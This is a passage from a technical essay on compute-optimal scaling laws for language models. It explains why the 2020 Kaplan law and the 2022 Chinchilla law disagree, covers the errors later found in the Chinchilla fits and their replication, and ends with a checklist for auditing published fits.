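| 0.88 (2020, unadjusted) | 58 times | 1.7 times | 58 billion weights, 35 billion tokens |
| 0.73 (2020, adjusted) | 29 times | 3.5 times | 29 billion weights, 69 billion tokens |
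| 0.50 (2022) | 10 times | 10 times | 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens |

Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that "big models may be more important than big data." They also warned that, without a theory, it was difficult to know when their laws could be trusted. At large enough scale, the laws contradicted each other, because the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for the few tokens that compute-optimal training would use. The two predictions met at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ operations and a trillion weights, give or take a factor of ten. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point.

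Developers reached this region within about two years. The law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and of several models after it:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
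| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

By the 6ND rule, Megatron-Turing NLG used about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, which is where the two formulas intersect. But none of these developers followed the law exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the adjusted law gives roughly 520 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. The 2020 paper had noted that hardware limits usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than the law advised.

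### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues used three procedures, which gave exponents between 0.46 and 0.50. One procedure implied that a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 did. They first tested their law against the old one by training a model of the size each law recommended for 10²¹ operations, and the model sized by their law was clearly better.

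Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in four. It averaged 65.1 per cent on BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, against Gopher's 54.4, and scored 82.3 per cent on RACE-h, a reading test taken from school examinations, against Gopher's 71.6. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on nearly all the tests for which both had comparable scores. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on how well Chinchilla predicted text, because it was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, which made its training data more likely to include the test passages.

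The loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated from the Chinchilla experiments gives an idea of what the old law cost. Here are three ways to spend 5.88 × 10²³ operations, with the share of that compute that a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss:

| Split | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted 2020 law | 816 billion | 120 billion | 2.037 | 15% |
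| Gopher's size | 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.992 | 54% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 100% |

A developer who followed the 2020 law exactly would have wasted more than four-fifths of the compute. The figures depend on a formula fitted to the 2022 experiments, so they are not independent evidence against the law. The first row also lies far from most of the runs in the fit. But the figures show why the direction of the advice mattered so much. Gundlach and colleagues derived a general formula for this waste while estimating algorithmic progress.

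The Chinchilla comparison couldn't show why the 2020 law was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed learning-rate schedules that were too long for the runs. They argued that losses recorded early in a 131-billion-token schedule made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was, and that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the data. They also pointed out that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million weights, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

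"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) gave good evidence that a mismatched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but it did not show that the mismatch changes the exponent. Nobody published a test of that for two years.

### Reproducing the error and removing it

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the disagreement as a fault to be traced. They first reproduced the 2020 result with a more modern transformer, then changed the suspect settings until the exponent matched the 2022 one. The project took more than 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million weights, and found the best size at budgets from about 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages:

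| Settings | Exponent | R² of the fit | Best tokens per weight | Growth in model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 | 47 times |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 | 26 times |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 | 16 times |
| Matched learning-rate decay as well | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 | 14 times |
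| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 | 10 times |

R² is the share of the variation in the points that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 means a perfect fit. On a second dataset, similar to the one OpenAI used, the exponents were 0.864, 0.699, 0.603, 0.574 and 0.518.

**The last layer.** Kaplan and colleagues left the table of token vectors out of the model size, and in doing so also left the transformer's last multiplication out of the compute. A transformer begins by looking up each token's vector in this table, which takes almost no arithmetic. It ends by multiplying its result by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot. The same table can be used for both steps, as in SmolLM3, and Porian and colleagues suspect that this sharing led to the error.

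Leaving the last layer out of the count hardly matters for a large model. The largest model in the reproduction has 901.7 million weights with the last layer and 825.9 million without it, a difference of 8 per cent. The smallest has 5.17 million with it and only 0.33 million without it, so excluding the layer omits 94 per cent of the compute.

A calculation shows how this changes the exponent. Suppose that the true exponent is 0.5 and that both models train on 20 tokens per weight. The larger model then has 174 times as many weights as the smaller, trains on 174 times as many tokens, and uses about 30,000 times the compute. If the researcher leaves out the last layer, the larger model seems to have 2,495 times as many weights and to use 434,000 times the compute. The exponent becomes

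ln 2,495 / ln 434,000 = 0.60.

The miscount also understates how much compute the smallest models use, so they are more likely to come out as optimal at small budgets, which steepens the line further.

The 2020 team left word vectors out of their measure of model size because this gave a cleaner law. When they included the vectors, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but without them, models of different depths fell on a single curve.

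The learning-rate warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, in every run. A model with 5.17 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, sees only 103 million tokens, so its training would end before the learning rate reached 7 per cent of its peak. Getting past the warm-up on a small compute budget requires an even smaller model trained on many more tokens. At larger budgets the warm-up is a small part of the run and no longer affects this choice. The best number of tokens therefore starts too high and grows too slowly with budget, which makes the best model size appear to grow too fast.

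Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of weights. The best runs then lasted at least five times as long as their warm-up. Porian and colleagues note that the problem was visible in one of the 2020 paper's charts, where the best number of steps for many budgets was near or below 3,000.

Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed the learning-rate decay as the explanation. The best runs in the reproduction never used more than 10 billion tokens, by which point the original schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent, so they effectively had no decay. Giving every run a schedule that ended with its budget lowered the loss substantially, even at the larger budgets, but moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The best model size at a budget depends on how the candidates compare with one another, so a change that improves all of them by similar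 amounts barely changes which size is best.

With batches of 524,288 tokens, the model that trains on 103 million tokens gets fewer than 200 steps, so at small budgets a smaller model trained on more tokens does better. Porian and colleagues swept the batch size and learning rate on small models and fitted power laws to the best values. The fits gave a batch of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013 for the smallest model, and 1.3 million tokens and 0.0024 for the largest. The fixed settings, a batch of 524,288 tokens and a learning rate of 0.003, suited models with a few hundred million weights but made small ones train worse.

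The team nearly repeated the old mistake in its sweep by holding β2 at 0.95 at first. In AdamW, β2 controls how many recent steps the optimizer averages over to estimate the typical size of a weight's gradient, roughly 20 steps at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Small batches have noisy gradients and need the longer average, so they performed poorly with β2 fixed at 0.95. Clear trends appeared once the team varied β2 too.

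The final experiment kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up and gave an exponent of 0.497. Its law, extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, predicts a model within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's size. Learning rate decay is therefore not needed to get the 2022 exponent, though it is still worth using because it lowers the loss.

### How much each correction deserves

The last experiment dropped the decay, so the fair comparison for tuning is with the result before decay was added. On that comparison, the three corrections that matter have similar effects: 0.129 for the last layer, 0.104 for the warm-up and 0.105 for tuning.

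Corrections made in sequence can get too much or too little credit, as in any ablation of this kind. One further experiment helps here. Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the old compute count and the long warm-up, which completes a small factorial table:

| | Old batch size, learning rate and β2 | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old count and warm-up | 0.835 | 0.717 |
| Corrected count and warm-up | 0.602 | 0.497 |

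Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.118 in the first row and 0.105 in the second, so its effect hardly depends on when the team made the change. The 0.717 is also close to the adjusted value of 0.73 from 2020, so the adjustment for batch size had apparently worked as intended but left the other two errors in place. No similar check shows how much of the remaining 0.22 comes from the last layer and how much from the warm-up.

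Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per weight, the ratio the 2022 law recommends. This is a weakness of the study because settings tuned for one ratio may favour it, and Li and colleagues had reason to worry that researchers find the ratio they expect. Porian and colleagues reply that the old settings already suited small models with many tokens per weight, so tuning for those runs would have gained little. An analysis of their sweep supports this, and the tuned settings also gave an exponent near 0.5 on the second dataset, which had not been used for tuning. The study's largest compute budget was still more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

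### An explanation from published numbers

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same answer in the same month with hardly any model training. They worked out what exponent a researcher would find if the 2022 loss formula were true but the researcher left word vectors out of the parameter count and studied models as small as those of 2020.

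If a transformer's depth and width grow together, the weights in its layers grow with the cube of the width, while the word vectors grow only in proportion to it. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song estimated

total weights = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N here leaves out the word vectors. At N = 1 million, the word vectors make up 83 per cent of the total. At 10 million they make up about half, at a billion 4.5 per cent, and at Chinchilla's size 0.3 per cent.

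They put this relation into the loss formula and simulated training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion weights. The best model size no longer followed an exact power law, but a power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.78 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, and 0.74 with the original ones. Both are close to the 2020 law's 0.73, although the formulas' true exponents are 0.51 and 0.46, respectively.

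Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total weights each. Counting all the weights gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the word vectors gave 0.74. Using the best learning rate for each model instead of one rate for all lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49. They also tested the change that was supposed to have corrected the 2020 result, which was to use several learning-rate decay schedules of different lengths for each model instead of one. This raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49.

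Both papers found that miscounting compute was the largest single error, that decay mattered little, and that using one learning rate for all sizes can distort the exponent. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap to the miscount, whereas in the larger experiments it accounts for 0.129 out of 0.338.

The two explanations disagree partly because they start from different exponents. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, from which the 2020 team had already removed most of the effect of batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88. They also cover different model sizes. The simulation goes down to 790 weights, where nearly the whole model is word vectors, but the smallest model in the reproduction has 331,000 by the same count. The simulation assumes that the loss formula holds for models tens of thousands of times smaller than any used to fit it. It also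 assumes that every model trains equally well, and it has no warm-up, so it can't show the effect of a bad one. For these reasons the account with three causes is more convincing, and the simulation is best read as strong support for one of them.

The papers also recommend slightly different ways to count parameters. Pearce and Song would include all the weights, partly because word vectors carry meaning. Porian and colleagues include the last layer but leave out the lookup table at the input, because they want a count that gives the right compute. Either choice removes most of the distortion.

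### A straight line with the wrong slope

The reproduction of the faulty law had an R² of 0.999 on RefinedWeb, slightly higher than the corrected law's 0.997. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent was 0.82 to 0.85, and nothing in the fit indicated that the true value might be 0.5.

The reason is simple algebra. Suppose that the best model size is GC^a and that a mistake multiplies it by kC^s. The researcher measures

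kG × C^(a+s),

which is still a perfect power law. If the mistake is the same at every scale, s is zero and the line only moves up or down. If it changes steadily with scale, the line stays straight and tilts. The last layer, the warm-up and the batch size all caused errors of this second kind, large for small models and small for large ones. Together they made s about 0.34, which means that the error changes by a factor of 2.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. Between the largest budget in the reproduction and Chinchilla's, this adds up to a factor of 30.

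Larger models would have helped to expose the error, because the distortions fade with size and the line must eventually bend. But the surest test was to vary what the 2020 team had held fixed. Without a theory to predict the exponent, Porian and colleagues found the causes by varying more parameters, helped by some arithmetic about how many operations each part of the model uses.

With the original method, a researcher could have predicted the next model's loss quite well and still chosen the wrong size for it, so a good forecast would not have exposed the error. In the reproduction, the long warm-up and large batches made the measured losses too high, and leaving out the last layer made the compute count too low. These effects nearly cancelled, so the curve of lowest loss against compute almost matched the one from the fully corrected experiment.

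### What later work adds

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the older explanation, which attributes the 2020 law to the use of early training results instead of runs trained to convergence. But according to both the 2020 and 2022 papers, compute-optimal training stops well short of convergence. The overlong warm-up also came from a schedule designed for training to convergence. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares published exponents, instead adopts the explanation with three causes.

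*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the 2022 analysis in various ways and concluded that its guidance holds up. That does not mean the exponent is always 0.5. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found 0.578 on the Reddit-based dataset where Porian and colleagues found 0.518. The reason for the difference is unsettled. DeepSeek credited the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's models trained on the same text more than once.

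Other recent papers have returned to the 2020 formula for the loss itself:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D).

The 2020 formula has four constants and no term for the unpredictability of text, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as N and D grow. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted it to compute-optimal runs and used the fit to predict the loss of runs with other ratios of tokens to weights. The average R² was 0.50, compared with 0.78 for the 2022 formula. The calculated uncertainty in the predictions was almost the same, 0.049 for the 2020 formula and 0.048 for the 2022 one, but the typical errors were 0.366 and 0.242. As with the allocation exponent, the calculated uncertainty left out most of the error. Some of the error arose because the fitting program sometimes failed to move two of the constants from their starting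 values.

The old formula's coupling of N and D may be worth keeping. It puts both inside the same power, so the benefit of more tokens depends on the size of the model, unlike in the 2022 formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines this coupling with the exponents of the 2022 formula. On one large collection of runs, the combination cut the prediction error by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. For runs far outside the fitted range in both model size and training length, it did about as well as the 2022 formula.

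## Errors in the Chinchilla fits and how they were found

Hoffmann and colleagues' surface fit recommended 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, while their estimate from training curves was 67 billion. An error in the fitting program caused most of the gap. Researchers outside DeepMind found signs of the error in a chart.

### Losses recovered from a chart

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to repeat the surface fit. They worked from a chart in the 2022 paper that plots each model as a dot, with training compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and final loss shown by colour. The chart was a vector graphic, so the file stored every position and colour as numbers. They converted the positions into numbers of operations and weights, and estimated each loss by matching the dot's colour to the scale beside the chart. The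 scale had 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01.

They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. They set aside five with very high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and fitted the loss formula to the other 240 by the published recipe. The constants came out differently:

| Constant | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
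|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

E and β each moved by about four standard errors, too much to be due to chance. In 90 per cent of the runs, the refit was closer to the measured loss than the published constants were. Its allocation exponent was 0.513, in line with the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other two procedures, so the formula itself had not caused the disagreement.

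### An optimizer that stopped too soon

Another clue was the confidence interval that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the allocation exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. A researcher can compute such an interval with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing a new set of runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitting the formula to each set. The spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which runs were in the data.

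Besiroglu and colleagues did this 4,000 times and got a standard error of 0.018. That makes an 80 per cent interval 2 × 1.28 × 0.018, or about 0.05, wide. The published interval was 50 times narrower. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval that narrow would need 50² = 2,500 times as many runs:

240 × 2,500 = 600,000.

Besiroglu and colleagues report that Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, explained the cause on Twitter after the first version of the replication appeared. His team had averaged the penalty over the runs when they should have summed it.

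The average penalty and the summed penalty are lowest at the same constants. But L-BFGS, the algorithm that searched for the constants, stops when its progress falls below a threshold. A run that the formula misses by 1 per cent has a penalty of only 0.001 × (0.01 − 0.0005) = 0.0000095. Averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement 400 times smaller than in the sum, so the search stopped while the constants were still some way from the best ones.

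The same fault caused the narrow interval. In each bootstrap refit, the search stopped close to where it had started, so all the refits produced nearly the same estimates.

The loss formula is especially prone to this, as Czech and colleagues showed on noise-free data from a surface with very unequal exponents. The fitting error curved about 350 billion times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. The steep directions were mostly changes in α and β, and the flat ones were almost entirely changes in A and B. A search can therefore settle the exponents and then stop because progress has slowed, before A and B reach their proper values.

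### What the rounding cost

A further problem was that the 2022 paper rounded β to 0.28. The replicators found the more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file.

Rounding β down by 0.0049 has a large effect because β is an exponent on the number of training tokens, D. It multiplies the data term, B/D^β, by D^0.0049. For 100 billion tokens, this factor is 1.13, which raises the term from 0.30 to 0.34. The resulting error of 0.04 in the predicted loss is eight times a typical standard deviation across seeds of 0.005.

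To separate the two faults, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated how probable the recovered losses were under each set of constants. The logarithm of this probability was 562 for the printed constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding accounts for 87 per cent of the gap between the printed constants and the refit. The remaining 42 is large, because a refit with five free constants would gain only about 2.5 on average if the unrounded values were correct.

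The constants imply quite different splits of Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations. The last column shows how much compute each split would waste, assuming the refit is correct.

| Constants | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 32.5 billion | 3.02 trillion | 93 | 21% |
| Original, unrounded | 40.7 billion | 2.41 trillion | 59 | 11% |
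| Refit | 73.0 billion | 1.34 trillion | 18 | 0% |
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | under 1% |

Besiroglu and colleagues say the original fit implies an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per weight. The ratio depends on the budget, and with the unrounded constants it reaches 70 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The unrounded constants also reproduce the 40 billion weights that the 2022 paper recommended for Gopher's budget. The early stopping therefore made the paper's own estimate less accurate, while the rounding introduced errors into calculations that other people made from the printed formula.

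### A dispute about the vertical axis

In April 2024, a post on the blog Shape of Code, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, challenged the replication after reading the chart's data again, this time directly from the PDF file. The post's compute values agreed with the replication's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10 per cent.

The chart has no tick marks on its vertical axis, so the replicators had estimated the height of each label's centre. The blogger used a dashed line marked 40B as a reference and concluded that the replicators had misplaced some of the labels. The replicators replied that the line was at about 39.5 billion. The blogger then found the line at 39.554 billion in the neighbouring chart, and noted that this small difference from 40 billion was enough to produce the 10 per cent.

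The post still offers corrected label positions, but they assume a line at exactly 40 billion. In the replicators' version, each factor of ten takes up 97.418 units of height, and the dashed line is 39.241 units below the 100-billion mark. That puts it at

100 × 10^(−39.241/97.418) = 39.55 billion,

which matches the neighbouring chart. The replicators probably had the sizes right. The answer matters little in any case. When the blogger refitted the formula with the altered sizes and bootstrapped it, α came out at 0.33 instead of 0.35, and β stayed at 0.37.

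### Five runs that change the advice

The five runs that the replicators left out matter more than the axis. In an appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues put them back, report a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per weight, and conclude that nothing important changes. The constants in the same appendix tell against this. With α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, the allocation exponent is

0.452 / (0.345 + 0.452) = 0.567,

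although the table lists it as 0.512. At Chinchilla's budget, these constants recommend about 124 billion weights and 6 tokens per weight. Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all with budgets below 10²¹ operations, and also got 0.567.

There is a good case for leaving out the five runs, because the formula fits them badly and nobody plans to train a large model on less than half a token per weight. But these 2 per cent of the runs can move the recommended ratio from 18 tokens per weight to 6. Training at the lower ratio would waste fairly little compute, about 10 per cent according to the 240-run fit.

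### Which errors in model size matter

The model sizes in the 2022 paper are uncertain. An appendix lists the dimensions and sizes of 50 models, and in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues recalculated the sizes from the dimensions. For each model, they added up the parameters in the table of word vectors and in each layer's four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices. The total differed from the listed size for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and by as much as 15.2 per cent.

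Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four matched the reported parameter counts of 44 of the 50 models. The smallest model, for example, has 8 layers and a width of 512. Its word vectors have 16.5 million weights and its feed-forward matrices have 16.8 million. Four attention matrices per layer add 8.4 million, for a total of 42 million. Five add 10.5 million, which gives the 44 million reported in the paper.

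Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with each of the three sets of model sizes. All three fits gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. This ratio fell slightly as compute grew, by 1.2 for every tenfold increase with the listed sizes and by 0.6 with the standard count.

They then distorted the sizes on purpose to find out what would have changed the result:

- **The same percentage error for every model.** The fit absorbs this into A and leaves α alone. If every size were 10 per cent too high, the recommended ratio would be about 9 per cent too low at every budget, and it would still not change with scale.
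- **The same number of weights added to or taken from every model.** This distorts small models most. Changes of up to 40 million weights, nearly the size of the smallest model, moved α from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at 0.37, the allocation exponent would go from 0.65 to 0.43.
- **A percentage error that grows or shrinks steadily with size.** This tilts the law directly. If a tenfold difference in size looked like a 12.6-fold one, α would be 9 per cent too low and the allocation exponent would rise from 0.51 to 0.54.
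- **Random errors.** These widen the confidence intervals and, when large, push up the recommended ratio.

The 2020 scaling law was wrong because of errors that changed with model size. The ambiguity in the 2022 model sizes mostly doesn't change with size, so it does little harm. However, the tests cover only miscounted weights. A bad learning rate for small models would also distort the law, and refitting the same losses can't reveal that.

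### Why a parabola misses the minimum

The errors described so far all concern the surface fit. Czech and colleagues showed that the IsoFLOP procedure, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, also has faults and gives wrong answers even on perfect data.

Take a fixed budget and let w be the logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size, so that w = 0 at the minimum. Call the size term at the minimum P. Close to the minimum, the loss formula becomes approximately

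L = L_min + (αP/2)(α + β)w² + (αP/6)(β² − α²)w³.

The w² term is a parabola. When α and β are equal, the w³ term vanishes and the loss curve is symmetrical, but otherwise one side is steeper than the other. A parabola is always symmetrical, so the minimum of the best fit is too far towards the shallow side. When α is larger than β, the fit overestimates the best model size and underestimates the best number of tokens.

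The w³ term grows quickly with distance from the minimum, so using a wider range of model sizes increases the error. With the exponents printed in the Chinchilla paper and sizes from half to twice the optimal size, the procedure gives a token count that is 0.3 per cent too low. With sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimal size, the error is 5.1 per cent. If α is three times β, which is roughly the ratio found in studies of some other kinds of data, the errors for these two ranges are 1.7 and 23 per cent.

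If the range is equally wide at every budget, the error is the same percentage each time. The fitted line then has the right slope, which gives the correct allocation exponent, but it sits too high or too low, so the recommended sizes are wrong.

A wrong guess about where the minimum lies causes a separate error. Suppose that α and β are both 0.31, so the valley is symmetrical, and the experimenter trains models with a sixth, a third and two thirds of the best number of weights. Even without seed noise, the parabola through these three losses has its minimum about 4 per cent below the best size. Czech and colleagues found that a narrow range makes this error worse, because fewer of the runs lie near the true minimum. The choice of range is therefore a trade-off between errors from a lopsided valley and errors from a wrong guess about the minimum.

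The worst case is a guess that gets steadily further off as the budget grows. This tilts the fitted line, so the error grows as the line is extended beyond the data. In the simulations, when the guess went from perfect to three times off and the exponents were very unequal, the recommended number of tokens was wrong by up to 35 per cent at 10²⁴ operations.

### What the Llama 3 experiments may have cost

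Meta used IsoFLOP curves to plan Llama 3 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Czech and colleagues recovered the losses from Meta's chart and repeated the procedure. They got an exponent of 0.5368 for the growth of training tokens, which rounds to Meta's published 0.537. They then fitted the loss surface to the same points and compared the two methods' recommendations at the full budget.

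The parabolas gave about 60 per cent more tokens than the surface fit, and so a model about five eighths as large. If the surface fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute. Czech and colleagues put this at $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. They assume $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed. But their total works out at about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is roughly the H100's usual full peak for 16-bit training. At half that speed, the waste would cost about $2.8 million.

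Unequal exponents can't explain much of the waste, because α and β are nearly equal in the Llama 3 fit. In a simulation with that surface and deliberately misplaced model sizes, the waste was only 0.2 per cent. When the researchers removed runs far from the minimum and budgets at which the losses barely formed a valley, the two methods nearly agreed. Most of the waste therefore seems to come from where Meta's runs lay.

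The reference in this comparison is also a fit, extrapolated to a compute budget 3,800 times larger than any in the data, and nobody has trained the model it predicts to be optimal. The estimate gives a reason to distrust the parabolas and a rough idea of how much their error could matter, but it doesn't establish the right size for Llama 3.

Czech and colleagues also promote their own replacement, VPNLS. For any given α and β, the loss formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of all three at once. VPNLS tries a grid of values for α and β, solves for the other constants at each point, and refines the best pair. This removes the flat directions in which L-BFGS tends to stop early. In noisy simulations built to be hard for parabolas, the largest error in the allocation exponent was 34 per cent with VPNLS, 44 per cent with the careful surface fit of the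 2022 recipe, and 716 per cent with parabolas.

VPNLS has a modest advantage over a properly run surface fit, but it minimises squared errors in the loss, and its shortcut doesn't carry over directly to the Huber penalty on logarithms that most studies use. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) make this objection in *Ambiguous Fits* and add that, in their experience, the Huber penalty gives better forecasts, though they report no systematic test.

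### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even with a perfect optimizer, very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

The original and refitted Chinchilla constants predict similar losses at the scale of the experiments but diverge at larger budgets. With unlimited compute, the loss approaches 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the refit, but the data term shrinks faster in the refit. With 20 tokens per weight, the two formulas predict losses of 2.204 and 2.219 at 3 × 10²¹ operations, the largest budget in the IsoFLOP experiments. At 300 times that budget, they predict 1.907 and 1.962, so the gap grows from 0.015 to 0.056. Under the refit, reaching 1.907 would take 15 times as much compute as the original formula predicts.

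Those two sets of constants don't fit equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for sets that do, using four collections of real runs: 123 from the Chinchilla experiments, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from Delphi, an open project. For each collection, they took these steps:

1. Fit the loss formula by the usual method, running L-BFGS from 3,125 starting points, and note the fitting error.
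2. Search for other constants with the same fitting error or a lower one.
3. Among these, keep the two sets that predict the highest and the lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per weight.
4. Compare how much compute each of the two says a developer needs to reach the same loss.

The two answers differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. A budget based on the optimistic fit could be too small by that factor, and the pessimistic fit matched the existing runs at least as well.

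Part of this range comes from poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a program that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. It divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting error that any constants in each box could have. It discards every box that can't beat the best fit so far and splits the others. They found that the usual method had produced fitting errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. For Llama 3, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than the search from 3,125.

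A stricter search would therefore rule out some of the alternatives, but nobody yet knows how many. The program can prove a range of forecasts for a formula with three constants, but they didn't have enough compute to do this for five constants at the necessary precision. In a three-constant example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible error gave forecasts that differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the largest budget. They built that example to be ambiguous, using ten noisy points from a curve that bends in the middle. It shows that such disagreement can survive good optimization, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

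These ranges also concern the loss at a fixed ratio of tokens to weights. They show that a forecast of the next model's quality can be far off, which is separate from the question of how to divide its compute. A developer can narrow the ranges by training a few larger models. Delphi's developers trained seven, with up to 10²³ operations, and kept them out of the fit to check their forecasts.

### How to audit a published fit

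Someone who has a published scaling law and its data can find most of these faults in an afternoon, without training anything:

1. **Repeat the paper's own example.** Put the printed constants into the formula and calculate the best model size for a budget that the paper discusses. If the answer differs from the paper's, look for unrounded constants.
2. **Plot the errors.** Subtract each measured loss from the predicted one and plot the differences against model size, tokens and compute. They should scatter around zero. A run of errors with the same sign means that the constants or the formula are wrong.
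3. **Refit with a stricter optimizer.** Start from many different points, tighten the stopping rule, and multiply the fitting error by 1,000. The best constants shouldn't move.
4. **Check the interval against the number of runs.** Bootstrap the fit. If the published interval is 50 times narrower than the result, the paper needed 2,500 times as many runs.
5. **Remove the extremes.** Refit without the runs that have the most or fewest tokens per weight, then without the smallest models. Count the weights with and without word vectors.
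6. **Inspect every IsoFLOP curve.** The minimum should have runs on both sides, about equally far away, at all budgets. Fit the loss surface to the same runs and compare.
7. **Collect rival fits.** Keep every set of constants that fits nearly as well as the best, and work out what each one recommends and predicts at the target budget.

Every step except the first requires the individual losses. If a paper shows them only in a chart, a reader may be able to recover them as the replicators did, provided the chart is a vector graphic.

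### What is left of the Chinchilla law

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute, so the finding that Gopher was too large for its budget doesn't depend on a fitted curve. The corrected surface fit still supports the advice to increase model size and training tokens at similar rates, as do separate experiments by Porian and colleagues on other text.

Twenty tokens per weight is still a rough guide near Chinchilla's scale. Under the 240-run fit, training at either 6 or 59 tokens per weight would waste only about a tenth of the compute. The experiments therefore can't determine the best ratio precisely, but developers don't need a precise value.

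Researchers should no longer use the surface fit's original constants, its narrow interval, or its recommendation of 40 billion weights for Gopher's budget. Other researchers had also used the constants to test theories of why scaling laws exist and to work out how far past the optimum to train a model that many people will use. The estimate of E, which is supposed to represent the unpredictability of text, has moved from 1.69 to 1.82 and depends on which runs are included in the fit.

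The law is much less precise for the largest models. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight. At 10²⁶ operations, that range corresponds to a model with between 650 billion and 2 trillion weights.

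## What parameter variation tells its users without a theory

A practitioner who halves the batch size and gets a lower loss has learned that one network did better than another. A careful record is enough to know what happened at the tested settings. Predicting what would happen at other settings, such as whether smaller batches would help other networks of the same kind, requires a relation that holds between the tested points. Explaining why smaller batches helped, for example because they allow more steps, requires still more evidence.

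### Explanation as answering what-if questions

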